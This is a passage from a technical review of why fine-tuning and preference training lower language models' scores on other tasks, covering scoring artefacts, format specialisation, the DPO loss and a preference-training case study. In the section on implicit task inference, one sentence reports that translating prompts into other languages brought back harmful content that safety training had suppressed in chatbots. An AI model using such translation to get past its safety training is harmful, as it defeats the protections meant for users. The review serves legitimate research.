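| After 20 steps | 85.2% | 14.8% | 0.1% |
| About halfway | 58.7% | 21.7% | 19.6% |
| End of training | 63.6% | 25.8% | 10.6% |

The late recovery came from fewer format breaks, while wrong labels kept increasing. Even if every remaining format break counted as correct, final accuracy would be 74.2%, almost 20 points below the starting accuracy. Many of the breaks were invented labels such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, which has the capitals and underscores of a real label but isn't on the list. Whether these count as format failures is debatable, since the model also failed to choose a category.

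In Yuan's remaining task, writing a request to a software tool in JSON, the eight runs lost 45 answers in total. Of these, 35 had the wrong ticker and only 3 broke the JSON format, so repairing the format would have left most of the losses in place.

Normalisation rules can't anticipate every form of answer, so some researchers use a language model as the judge. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which uses 406 questions on Indian financial regulation, using a judge reduced the errors counted for Gemma 3 4B from 86 to 24. The remaining error rate was 1.7 to 3 times that of the other models profiled, so answer format explained only part of the gap. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) proposes having the model generate its final answer again instead of extracting it by rule, and reports better results on benchmarks and in human evaluation. A judge or a second generation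 can also make mistakes, so its output needs to be checked by hand.

### Changing the prompt

Rescoring can't find an answer the model never gave, so the next check is to ask the same questions in another way. If the score recovers, as it did for InstructGPT's SFT model on DROP with a few-shot prompt, the skill probably survived. Conjugate prompting, which rewords a request to look less like the fine-tuning data, relies on the same reasoning.

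Evaluators can also vary the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Tuned models usually learn to answer inside a template, while base models normally work with plain text. Comparing each in its usual format reflects real use but changes both the model and the format. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) therefore tests both models with and without the template. If the tuned model falls behind only when the template is present, the template is a more likely cause than a lost skill.

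*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) compares the two formats on 200 mathematics questions per model, with the same solved example in every prompt. The template lowered accuracy for all six models, usually substantially.

The prompt's wording also matters, more for some models than for others. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned models on single tasks and tested them with the training format, with a readable instruction, and with bare inputs and outputs. The models did worst with the bare format. Llama3-8B performed similarly with the training format and the instruction, but matching the training format was crucial for early pre-training checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a smaller model.

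Software defaults can change the prompt without anyone noticing. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had recorded that 24% of one model's responses lacked the requested answer line, but in a new run only 1.1% did. Rescoring the old outputs gave 24.1% again, which ruled out the scorer as the cause. The chat template had caused the difference because it had switched off the model's reasoning by default.

### Scoring the options directly

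On multiple-choice questions, a developer can ignore the generated answer and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options. Suppose the correct answer is B, and after "Answer:" the model gives 60% to the word "The", 5% to B, 2% to A and 1% to C. The model would probably start a sentence, which the scorer might not be able to read. But B is the most probable of the three options, so this method marks the question correct.

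Shi and colleagues found that average scores on four benchmarks that require generated answers fell by 35 points, while MMLU, which they scored by option probabilities, fell by 0.4. This fits their explanation that the models had learned to give short answers like those in the training data and had kept most of their knowledge. But the four benchmarks also have different questions from MMLU, covering mathematics, code, reasoning and instruction following. Scoring the same questions both ways would better separate the effect of the scoring method from the effect of the questions.

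Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested for a format failure by changing only the prompt. All 12 of the fine-tuned models they compared had appeared to lose commonsense ability, by 3.0 points in the headline result. When they asked the same 300 questions again and allowed only a letter in reply, the deficit became a lead of 1.7 points. This led them to withdraw the claim of a loss, but it isn't evidence of improvement, because changing the random seed alone moved their overall benchmark score by 7.7 points.

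The letter-only prompt did not work for logic questions. The base model scored 29.6% on them, below the 33% expected from guessing, because it could no longer reason before answering. Option probabilities have the same weakness when the model can't reason first. A stable score without reasoning is good evidence that knowledge survived, but weak evidence that the model can still work through a long problem.

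### Showing the model the format

If a model seems to have the ability but answers in the wrong format, a few examples of the right format may be enough to fix it. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a small model on one example from each of several hundred tasks, then tested it on unseen classification tasks. Valid labels rose from 27% to 97% of responses, and accuracy rose from 12.78% to 43%.

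Choosing valid labels at random scored 42.6%, so nearly all of the improvement could have come from learning the format and then guessing, rather than from recovering the ability. The baseline for a recovered score should therefore be the score for guessing in the right format, not zero.

Kung and Peng also tried constrained decoding, which blocks any output that isn't a valid label. It raised the accuracy of T0, an older instruction-tuned model, from 34.03% to 51.31%. That is clearly above guessing, so format errors had been hiding some real ability. T0 overtook TK-Instruct, a competing model that had led it by 10 points without the constraint.

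Solved examples in the prompt don't always help. Shi and colleagues included three in their prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, but 45% of the responses after fine-tuning were still unreadable. Solved examples can also spoil a test of truthfulness or safety by showing the model how to behave. Harmon and colleagues suggest studying examples that show only the form of the question and answer.

### A comparison that depends on its set-up

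All of these problems appear in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, by Prateek Munjal and three colleagues at M42. The study compares eight base models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions. Each model answers every question 20 times, and a question counts as solved if at least one answer is right. These are the results on GSM8K, in percent.

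| Model | Tuned, zero-shot | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, 8 examples | Base, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 84.84 | 86.50 | 85.82 | 83.25 |
| SmolLM-3B | 72.02 | 86.50 | 90.07 | 93.25 |
| Llama3-3B | 61.86 | 56.71 | 81.27 | 73.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.93 | 97.65 | 96.06 | 92.95 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.02 | 97.72 | 97.42 | 96.21 |
| Llama3-70B | 58.15 | 90.82 | 91.51 | 95.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.90 | 96.59 | 95.83 | 97.12 |
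| Kimi-K2 | 67.63 | 98.86 | 95.83 | 97.88 |

Without examples, the base model outscores the tuned model in seven of the eight pairs, by as much as 32.67 points. With eight solved examples, each scores higher in four pairs. The tuned Qwen3-8B solves 96% of the problems after seeing examples, so it has not forgotten school mathematics. Four tuned models, from Qwen3-8B to the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2, all score between 67% and 70% without examples. Real losses of ability would be unlikely to produce such similar scores, but a shared problem with the prompt or the output format could.

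The base and tuned models also generated their 20 answers differently. The base models used CoT decoding, which starts each answer with a different first token. The tuned models sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which is so low that most of their answers would be nearly identical. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, 20 independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, while 20 copies of one attempt still have a 10% chance.

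The base models could also respond in free text, and a small language model then extracted the answer. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, although software repaired minor errors. Munjal and colleagues say they wanted to test base models with stronger sampling, and leave testing tuned models this way to future work.

On MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, the base model still beat the tuned one in seven of eight pairs when given one solved example, by 19.10 points for Llama3-70B. The tuned models may have lost some ability, but the uneven sampling explains the result at least as well. The base models led in all eight pairs on questions about risk, severity and diagnosis. These questions largely ask for clinical point scores, which are small whole numbers that a model can often get right by luck in 20 varied attempts. On calculations from laboratory values,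 three of the tuned models were ahead and the other gaps were under 9 points.

The choice of grader also mattered. On MATH-500, the tuned Qwen3-14B trailed its base model by 10.8 points with a standard grader but by only 0.8 with Math-Verify. Switching to Math-Verify also eliminated a 12.4-point gap for Qwen3-8B. But Math-Verify makes mistakes too, and in one case it failed to recognise two ways of typesetting ¼ as equal. The study is good evidence that prompts and graders can reverse a comparison between base and tuned models, but weak evidence that instruction tuning damages mathematical ability.

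### When the software needs the format

A format failure can still cause harm. If a database files its records under "Item 1", a lookup for "1" finds nothing. About halfway through Yuan's preference training, 37% of the extraction answers had this kind of mismatch. A user whose software needs the exact form should judge the model by the strict score. The normalised score helps the developer decide what to repair.

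Some format failures also cannot be fixed by a more forgiving parser. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025), which tests models on clinical notes, separates malformed output from output in which the parser finds no structured object at all. Most of the latter came from models repeating the same text endlessly. Kirouane and Petrocheilos concluded that most of the losses they saw were only apparent, but they still counted the failure to give answers in the requested format as a genuine loss.

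Sometimes the format is the ability being tested. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) reports that language models lost 5.6 to 8.5 points on average on four format-sensitive tasks after further training to handle images. It links the losses to the demand for controlled output, not to subject or difficulty alone. IFEval consists entirely of such demands. One of its tasks is to write a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. Before fine-tuning, one of Shi and colleagues' models wrote 155 words in lowercase. Afterwards it wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." The capital P alone breaks the instruction, so a scorer that ignored capitalisation would no longer test whether the model had followed it.

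## How skewed supervised data lowers other tasks

After SFT on short factual answers, one of Shi and colleagues' models answered a request for a letter with a single sentence, although its training data contained no instruction to stop writing letters. The quantity that SFT minimises helps explain this change.

### What the loss counts

For each token of an example response, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. As *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, the standard version ignores the prompts and averages over all the response tokens in a batch. Suppose a mixture has several formats, and format *i* supplies *n*ᵢ responses with an average of *l*ᵢ tokens. If *L*ᵢ is the average loss per token within that format, the total loss is

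*L* = Σ *s*ᵢ*L*ᵢ, where *s*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ*l*ᵢ / Σ *n*ⱼ*l*ⱼ

The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step, is the same weighted sum of the formats' gradients. Each format's weight is therefore proportional to its number of tokens, not its number of examples. Shi and colleagues' training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. In a mixture with equal numbers of both, the short answers would make up 30/370, or 8%, of the answer tokens. Equal shares would require about eleven short answers for every long one.

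Developers can change the shares by averaging the loss differently. Shi and colleagues average within each response first, so every response counts equally whatever its length. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a paper on an Nvidia model, describes SFT that starts with the per-token average and later switches to weighting every conversation equally, which keeps long outputs from dominating. The shares can also change through a common bug in training software, which averages the mean losses of small batches and so gives too much influence to batches with few response tokens. Two teams with identical data can therefore train on different effective mixtures.

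A format's share of the tokens only roughly indicates its share of the gradient, because the gradient also depends on how badly the model predicts each token. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) write the push on the model's output scores as 1 − *p* for the correct token and −*p* for every other token, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. If the model already gives the correct token a probability of 99%, the push on its score is 0.01, and if the model gives it 2%, the push is 0.98. A format that the model already predicts well therefore adds little to the gradient, even if it supplies many of the tokens.

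Ren and colleagues also work out what a training step on a new answer does to an old one. With step size η, to a first approximation,

change in log-probability of the old answer ≈ η × (gradient for the old answer · gradient for the new answer)

The product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so learning the new answer helps with the old one, and negative when they conflict. Damage can come from a few strong conflicts ("collision" in the paper's terms) or from many weak ones that add up ("erosion"). A dataset in a single format seems likely to cause erosion, since all its examples push the output the same way. Consistent with this, Ren and colleagues found that moving the new task into a separate response format reduced erosion while the model still learned the task.

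### Learning to answer "True"

The clearest demonstration is in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, where Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a 13-billion-parameter base model, on RTE. This dataset is extremely skewed, since it asks only whether one sentence follows from another and every answer is "True" or "False". During training, they repeatedly tested the model on other tasks, with one solved example in each prompt.

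- At the start, the model learned almost nothing except the format. Wang and colleagues made a copy of RTE with randomly shuffled labels, which could teach the format but not the task. The gradients from the real and shuffled data pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1.
- After 300 steps, 90% of the model's answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False".
- After 400 steps, the cosine similarity had dropped to about 0.2. By then the model was mostly learning which label was correct.
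- After 500 steps, more than 99% of its "translations" from English to German were "True" or "False".

Wang and colleagues call this format specialisation, where "format" includes the language, length, style and punctuation of the answers. When they asked the fine-tuned model to summarise a news story about Lewis Hamilton winning the Italian Grand Prix, it answered "True".

Their remedy, ProMoT, has two stages. The first stage freezes the model and trains a soft prompt, a short series of numerical vectors placed before the input. The vectors don't have to match real words, so training can adjust them freely. Training picks up the format first, so most of it should end up in the soft prompt. The second stage freezes the soft prompt, leaves it attached and trains the model, which now mainly has to learn which label is right. Afterwards, the user attaches the soft prompt for tasks in the RTE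 format and removes it for everything else.

| Task, with one solved example except for RTE | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (the training task) | 47.65 | 92.06 | 92.78 |
| CB (a similar task) | 46.43 | 73.21 | 66.07 |
| WiC (does a word have the same meaning twice?) | 49.69 | 50.00 | 51.41 |
| TriviaQA | 17.58 | 0.15 | 17.64 |
| Web Questions | 9.70 | 0.05 | 11.07 |
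| English to German | 3.97 | 0.00 | 2.02 |
| XSum (summaries) | 6.41 | 0.00 | 7.02 |
| WikiLingua (summaries) | 4.59 | 0.00 | 4.84 |
| **Average of eight tasks, without RTE** | **17.52** | **15.43** | **20.10** |

The average also includes translation into Romanian. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced scores on six of the eight tasks to zero or nearly zero, but the average fell by only 2.1 points because CB, which resembles RTE, gained almost 27 points.

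ProMoT kept the trivia scores and learned RTE just as well, so the content of RTE does not necessarily damage trivia performance. The order of the stages matters. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the model together, TriviaQA still fell to 0.75. Even with ProMoT, German translation lost about half of its already low score.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on skew, they used ordinary fine-tuning on a mix of RTE and English-to-French translation. TriviaQA scored 15.76, against 0.15 after RTE alone, so adding a second format prevented most of that loss. Scores on two other unseen tasks still fell almost as far as after RTE alone, to 0.44 for XSum summarization and 0.88 for German translation.

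Sun and Dredze found that fine-tuning OLMo-1B checkpoints on classification tasks left their scores on text-generation tasks 61.4% lower on average than the base model's. Fine-tuning on text-generation tasks changed classification scores by only 0.3%, which they could not distinguish from zero. But the base model's classification scores were already near chance, so they had little room to fall, and the scoring compared label probabilities instead of generated answers. Training on text generation can lower classification scores. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on French translation lowered the score on CB, a classification task, from 51.79 to 32.14 with four solved examples.

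Format specialisation still happens, but it is less obvious now that models have usually been instruction-tuned before further fine-tuning and few datasets contain only two possible answers. In Shi and colleagues' experiments with instruction-tuned models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters, the median response to IFEval prompts shrank from 190 words to 20, and the median solution on MATH-500 from 242 to 42. Across 60 fine-tuned models, those whose responses shortened most also tended to lose the most accuracy, with rank correlations from 0.77 on IFEval to 0.84 on BIG-Bench Hard. These models were trained with several methods, so part of the correlation may arise because some methods changed the model less than others.

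The IFEval pass rate fell by 11 points on instructions about length, but by 55 points or more on those asking for a particular structure or specific content, such as a required opening or ending. Overly short responses therefore can't explain all of the loss.

### The wrong task or a lost skill

Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed an explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). A prompt rarely states exactly what kind of task it is, so a model has to infer the task as well as carry it out. On their account, fine-tuning shifts this inference toward the tasks in the fine-tuning data, and the skills needed for other tasks may survive. In symbols,

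P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, task)

Suppose that, before fine-tuning, a model recognizes a trivia prompt as trivia 90% of the time, and answers correctly in 60% of those cases. If we ignore correct answers it gives by luck when it mistakes the prompt for another task, its accuracy is 54%. If fine-tuning on true/false questions lowers the recognition rate to 5%, accuracy falls to 3%, even though the model still answers correctly 60% of the time when it recognizes the prompt as trivia.

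Conjugate prompting tests whether fine-tuning has erased a skill or only suppressed it, by making the prompt look less like the fine-tuning data while still requiring the same skill. Most fine-tuning data are in English, so Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan translated prompts into other languages and translated the answers back. This recovered some of the ability to learn from examples in the prompt that instruction tuning had suppressed. It also brought back harmful content that safety training had suppressed in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Translation normally makes a task harder, so if it raises the score, the model must have kept the skill. If the score doesn't rise, that is much weaker evidence that the skill is gone, because the new prompt might still resemble the fine-tuning data or might be too hard.

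Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. In controlled experiments on synthetic data, they found that the first training steps on a new task can disrupt what they call task alignment, the model's fit to a task as distinct from its underlying knowledge.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) varied only how concentrated the answers in the fine-tuning data were. They trained a small model on made-up biographies with sentences such as "The hometown of [name] is [city]". They split the people into two groups and the possible answers into two halves, with group A's answers coming from the first half and group B's from the second. Once the model knew all these facts, they fine-tuned it on new people.

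When the new answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly for both groups. When they came only from group B's half, recall of group B's facts stayed mostly intact at first, but recall of group A's facts collapsed. Recall of group A's facts then partly recovered, although the model never saw them again, and then declined slowly.

The collapse happens because the new answers all lie in one half, so their errors push the model's internal representations in roughly the same direction at each training step, for old facts as well as new ones. This shared shift makes the model favor answers from that half over the correct answers about group A. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The collapse had therefore only hidden the facts, though the slow decline did damage individual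 ones.

They then tested OLMo 2 1B, a real pre-trained model, on facts it already knew.

| New facts | Recall of old facts during training | After removing one direction from each weight update |
|---|---|---|
| Invented people, with random answers | Fell, recovered, then slowly declined | Only the slow decline remained |
| Real products and their makers | Fell and never recovered | Most of the old facts came back |

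Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The experiments concern factual answers, and OLMo 2 1B is the only pre-trained model in them. The link to format specialisation is therefore an inference, though a fairly natural one, because a dataset whose answers are all "True" or "False" is an extreme case of concentrated answers.

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* that instruction tuning degrades a model's knowledge when it updates every parameter. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged, mainly taught the models how to begin a response. In their ratings, models trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples were more factual than models with every parameter trained on up to 326 times as many examples.

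Those ratings can't show whether the model has lost facts or stopped using them. Some of the paper's examples suggest that format is a cause. Models trained on long, detailed responses started correctly and then invented details to fill out the answer, while models trained on simplified versions of the same responses gave shorter answers and invented less. Skew toward long answers can therefore also reduce accuracy, even when the model knows enough to give a short correct answer.

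Developers often fine-tune on prompts without solved examples, which may make the resulting models worse at using the examples in few-shot prompts. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) analyses this mathematically for a simplified kind of attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. It shows that adding a few-shot objective for the target task helps mainly on that task and makes the model worse at learning from examples on others. Wang and colleagues had seen something similar in practice. When they put a solved RTE example into every training prompt, the model's TriviaQA score still fell to 0.03.

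### Training without written-out reasoning

A dataset can also be skewed toward final answers, with no examples of the reasoning that leads to them. Hyung Won Chung and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Flan-PaLM. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM on a large collection of tasks, with and without chain-of-thought examples. Without those examples, the fine-tuned model scored lower than the original PaLM on benchmarks that require a chain of thought. Adding a small set of chain-of-thought datasets raised those scores above the original model's without lowering scores on the other benchmarks. Because the comparison changes the training mixture, it is better evidence that skew caused the loss than a comparison of scores before and after fine-tuning.

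Leaving out reasoning examples doesn't always have this effect. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports on further tuning of Flan-PaLM models with data that used arbitrary symbols instead of the usual labels and contained no chains of thought. Chain-of-thought scores mostly stayed the same, but the 8-billion-parameter model had a significant drop on BIG-Bench Hard but none on MMLU. The paper has no explanation for the drop. Flan-PaLM's earlier training had included reasoning examples, which may have protected the models.

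Fine-tuning can weaken a model's chain-of-thought reasoning. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) reports that fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct often failed to write good chains of thought.

Fine-tuning a model that can either reason at length or answer directly can cause regressions whether or not the data includes direct answers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos built their Greek training data from 59,107 examples with written-out reasoning and 58,985 direct answers. Models trained without the direct answers could no longer switch properly between the two modes, but including them lowered accuracy and made the models skip the requested answer format more often. The researchers attribute most of the accuracy loss to the direct answers, and the effect appeared across 15 separately trained models.

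### One domain at a time

*NebulaExp-8B* provides evidence closer to current practice than these older results. Besides its final model, ZTE's team trained models on mathematics alone, code alone and general text alone, all from Qwen3-8B-Base with the same training settings. The single-domain models were trained on 100,000 to 150,000 examples, and the mixture had 150,000. The differences between the models therefore come mainly from the data.

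| Benchmark | Mathematics only | Code only | General text only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 42.50 | 33.33 | 31.67 | 44.17 |
| ZebraLogic | 26.30 | 22.80 | 63.90 | 61.50 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 20.36 | 23.35 | 22.75 | 23.65 |
| IFEval | 76.52 | 79.11 | 75.79 | 77.08 |
| LiveBench | 43.70 | 44.20 | 43.90 | 46.50 |

More data from a domain did not reliably produce a better score in that domain. The model trained on the mixture, which had only 17,000 code examples, scored slightly higher on LiveCodeBench than the code-only model. Training on the longest general texts, without any dedicated mathematics, gave 37.50 on AIME'24, compared with 29.17 for Qwen3-8B. However, the code-only model followed instructions better than the mixture-trained model on IFEval.

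The total LiveBench score hides a much larger difference. ZTE trained six models, each on 100,000 mathematics examples selected in a different way.

| LiveBench category | Qwen3-8B | Range of the six mathematics-only models |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 54.8 | 56.9 to 60.3 |
| Reasoning | 51.8 | 49.0 to 63.2 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 35.1 to 40.8 |
| Data analysis | 49.0 | 34.7 to 44.4 |
| Instruction following | 73.5 | 58.6 to 64.7 |
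| Language | 45.9 | 11.1 to 17.7 |

All six models scored at least 28 points below Qwen3-8B on language, so no choice of mathematics examples avoided the problem. But ZTE fine-tuned a base model, not Qwen3-8B, and that base model might have scored just as badly. If so, the models never gained the language skill during fine-tuning, rather than losing it. The low scores may also reflect answers in the wrong form rather than a lost ability. Either way, a developer who fine-tunes this base model on mathematics alone should expect poor language scores.

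Mathematics and code also did better with opposite kinds of examples. ZTE ranked examples by entropy, a scoring model's uncertainty about the next token of the response. It also used IFD, the model's loss on the response with the instruction divided by its loss without it. A low IFD means the instruction makes the response much easier to predict. The figures below are differences from Qwen3-8B.

| Examples selected | Mathematics data, AIME'24 | Code data, LiveCodeBench |
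|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy | +5.83 | −0.90 |
| Lowest entropy | +2.50 | +1.50 |
| Highest IFD | +3.75 | −5.98 |
| Lowest IFD | +1.66 | +0.90 |

Training data with high entropy and high IFD gave better results for mathematics, while data with low values gave better results for code. The data selection that did best on code scored 25.15 on LiveCodeBench but only 28.33 on AIME'24. ZTE attributes the conflict to the limited capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model and leaves open whether it also occurs in larger models.

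Only one of these four contrasts, IFD on code, exceeds 4 points. AIME'24 is a very small test, and training is noisy. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same configuration with three random seeds, the logic score ranged from 35.6 to 56.2, and the share of answers missing the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%. Their models and tests were different, so these ranges don't apply directly to ZTE's. Still, the gap in language scores, repeated over six training runs, is much stronger evidence than a 2-point difference between two kinds of mathematics data.

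### Which effects hold across models

All of ZTE's results come from one base model. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained 1,070 models to test how far patterns like these generalise. For their main comparison, they fine-tuned ten base models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, separately on each of ten datasets, using 1,000 examples per run. They compared each fine-tuned model with its own base model on 12 benchmarks, so any drop is a regression from the actual starting checkpoint.

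Several effects were broadly similar across models. Alpaca and UltraChat, two general instruction datasets, usually raised scores. Mathematics data helped most on mathematics, while Magicoder, a code dataset, helped with code and a wider range of other tasks. FLAN, a collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions, lowered scores on most benchmarks. The exception was Natural Questions, whose questions also appear in FLAN's training data.

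FLAN's results look like format specialisation, since much of the collection asks for brief answers to fixed kinds of question. Short answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Harada and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the average length of a dataset's examples and the dataset's effect on scores.

Similarity in meaning between a dataset and a benchmark was also a poor predictor of the gain, with a correlation of only 0.112, which was not statistically significant. Perplexity was a better predictor, with lower perplexity going with larger gains. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is low when the base model can already predict the text well. One possible reason for the correlation is that training on familiar text changes the model's output less and so preserves more of its existing abilities, but the study did not test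 this explanation.

Models from the same family responded to the datasets in similar ways, and five underlying patterns accounted for more than 90% of the variation in results across all the models. Benchmarks that rose and fell together in one model, such as the two mathematics tests, usually did so in others. The relationships between training datasets were much less consistent, and a pair could have similar effects on one model but conflicting effects on another. Results from another model can therefore help a developer choose which benchmarks to watch together, but the developer still has to test combinations of datasets on their own model.

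## How skewed preference pairs lower other tasks

SFT trains a model to imitate every response in the data. Preference data also contain responses to avoid, so skewed pairs can change a model in two ways. Training makes the shared features of the chosen responses more likely, as with the pairs in *CantoneseLLM v2* that favoured longer responses, and the shared features of the rejected responses less likely. The second effect can be much larger because of how the DPO loss works.

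### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a way to do without the reward model and the reinforcement learning that InstructGPT needed. The goal is the same: a high reward with little drift from a reference model, which is usually the SFT checkpoint. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, give the derivation. The model that best balances reward against drift satisfies

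reward = β × (log π − log π_ref) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

Here π is the probability the model gives to the whole response, π_ref is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. A developer can therefore calculate a reward from these probabilities.

DPO combines this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It puts the probability that someone prefers one response to another at σ(difference in reward), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). The two responses answer the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Let *C* be the change in the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the reference model, and *R* the same change for the rejected response. Then

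margin = β(*C* − *R*)

loss = −log σ(margin)

At the start of training, *C* and *R* are both zero, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the margin grows. Each pair's gradient is scaled by σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at the start, about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and about 0.001 at a margin of 7, so a pair has little influence once the model clearly separates its two responses.

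*C* and *R* are sums over tokens, so long responses can produce larger updates than short ones. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) proposed a variant that uses the average log-probability per token instead, drops the reference model, and sets a target for the minimum gap between the two responses' scores.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between *C* and *R*. With β at 0.1, these three outcomes have exactly the same loss.

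| Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22,000 times more likely | Unchanged | 1 | 0.31 |
| Unchanged | 22,000 times less likely | 1 | 0.31 |
| 22,000 times less likely | 485 million times less likely | 1 | 0.31 |

The factors look large because they apply to whole responses. A 200-token response becomes 22,000 times less likely if each token becomes 5% less likely.

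In the last row, the model has learned the preference but become much less likely to produce the preferred response, which Razin and colleagues (2025) call likelihood displacement. As Yuan summarises their work, the lost probability may move to responses that appear nowhere in the data. That can be harmless, but it is catastrophic if those responses mean the opposite of the preferred one. In Ren and Sutherland's (2025) analysis, the push against rejected text dominates the DPO gradient and concentrates some of the lost probability on whichever token was already the most likely at each position.

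Mathematics pairs are especially prone to this problem because the chosen and rejected responses can differ by a single token, such as "2 + 2 = 4" in one and "2 + 2 = 5" in the other. Meng and colleagues cite earlier research that found this problem and countered it by adding an SFT loss on the chosen response.

The added term, often called a retention term, gives

total loss = −log σ(margin) + λ × (−log-probability of the chosen response, per token)

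where λ sets its strength. The three outcomes in the table no longer tie. The first now has the lowest loss and the last the highest, so training has a reason to keep the chosen text likely. But the term applies only to the chosen responses in the dataset. It gives no direct protection to a task for which the dataset has no pairs.

### One preference run and three tasks

Yuan's study of company filings provides an example of training with this term. Preference training started from a Qwen3.5-4B checkpoint that had undergone SFT on 862 examples about filings. It ran for 180 steps of eight pairs each, with β and λ both set to 0.5 and log-probabilities averaged per token throughout. The 549 training pairs were of two kinds.

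- In 378 pairs, the chosen response was an analysis of about 190 to 226 words. GPT-4o-mini had made the rejected version by removing figures, dates and section references and cutting the text to about 86 to 100 words.
- In 171 pairs, the chosen response was a correct JSON request to a software tool. The rejected one had the same arguments but named the wrong tool. Both were about seven or eight words long.

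Long prose therefore made up 69% of the pairs and about 98% of the words in the chosen responses. Averaging per token gives each pair the same starting weight regardless of its length, so 69% is the better measure of the skew here.

The table gives mean accuracy in percent over the eight random seeds, with 160 items per task. Yuan saved the three middle checkpoints when the margin first passed 1, 3 and 5, so their step numbers vary by seed.

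| Steps | Margin | Extraction | Tool calls | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT checkpoint) | 0 | 97.5 | 98.8 | 93.8 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 98.8 | 91.9 | 85.2 |
| 24–30 | 1.1 | 99.5 | 93.9 | 81.6 |
| 84–98 | 3.1 | 98.8 | 89.1 | 58.7 |
| 112–138 | 5.1 | 97.9 | 93.0 | 62.6 |
| 180 | 6.7 | 97.0 | 95.2 | 63.6 |

From the first row to the last, extraction fell by 0.55 points, tool calls by 3.52 and routing by 30.16. Yuan had set out to test whether all three tasks would stay within 5 points of the SFT checkpoint. Extraction passed. Tool calls narrowly failed because the interval that allows for the choice of questions extended to a loss of 5.31 points. Five of the 160 tool-call items accounted for 28 of the 45 cases in which the SFT checkpoint had answered correctly and the later model did not. Routing failed in every run, with losses from 16.87 to 45.00 points.

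Tool-call accuracy also fell further during training than the final scores show. The mean was down almost 10 points about halfway through and then mostly recovered. In one run, accuracy fell to 76.9% before ending at 93.8%.

### How routing failed

Routing had dropped 8.6 points after only 20 steps, or 160 pairs. Yuan used a constant learning rate without the usual warm-up, which raises the rate gradually at the start of training. This may have caused part of the early drop.

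The biggest drop came next, between margins of about 1 and 3, mostly because invented labels rose from 0.7% to nearly 20% of outputs. The small recovery afterwards came from fewer invented labels, while wrong choices from the valid list kept increasing.

Accuracy fell by fairly similar amounts across seeds, but its recovery varied widely. In six of the eight runs, accuracy was lowest at the checkpoint with a margin of about 3. By the end, accuracy had recovered to 76.9% in one run but remained at 48.8% in another. The final share of invented labels ranged from 1.9% to 25.6%.

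### What happened to the probabilities

The margin grew almost entirely because the rejected responses became less likely. By the end of training, their average log-probability per token had fallen by 14.2, making them more than a million times less likely per token. The chosen responses' average had risen by just 0.05. At every checkpoint, changes in the chosen responses accounted for at most 4% of the margin. This fits the purpose of the SFT term, which is to keep the chosen responses likely, but without a run that omits the term, it is unclear how far their likelihood would have fallen.

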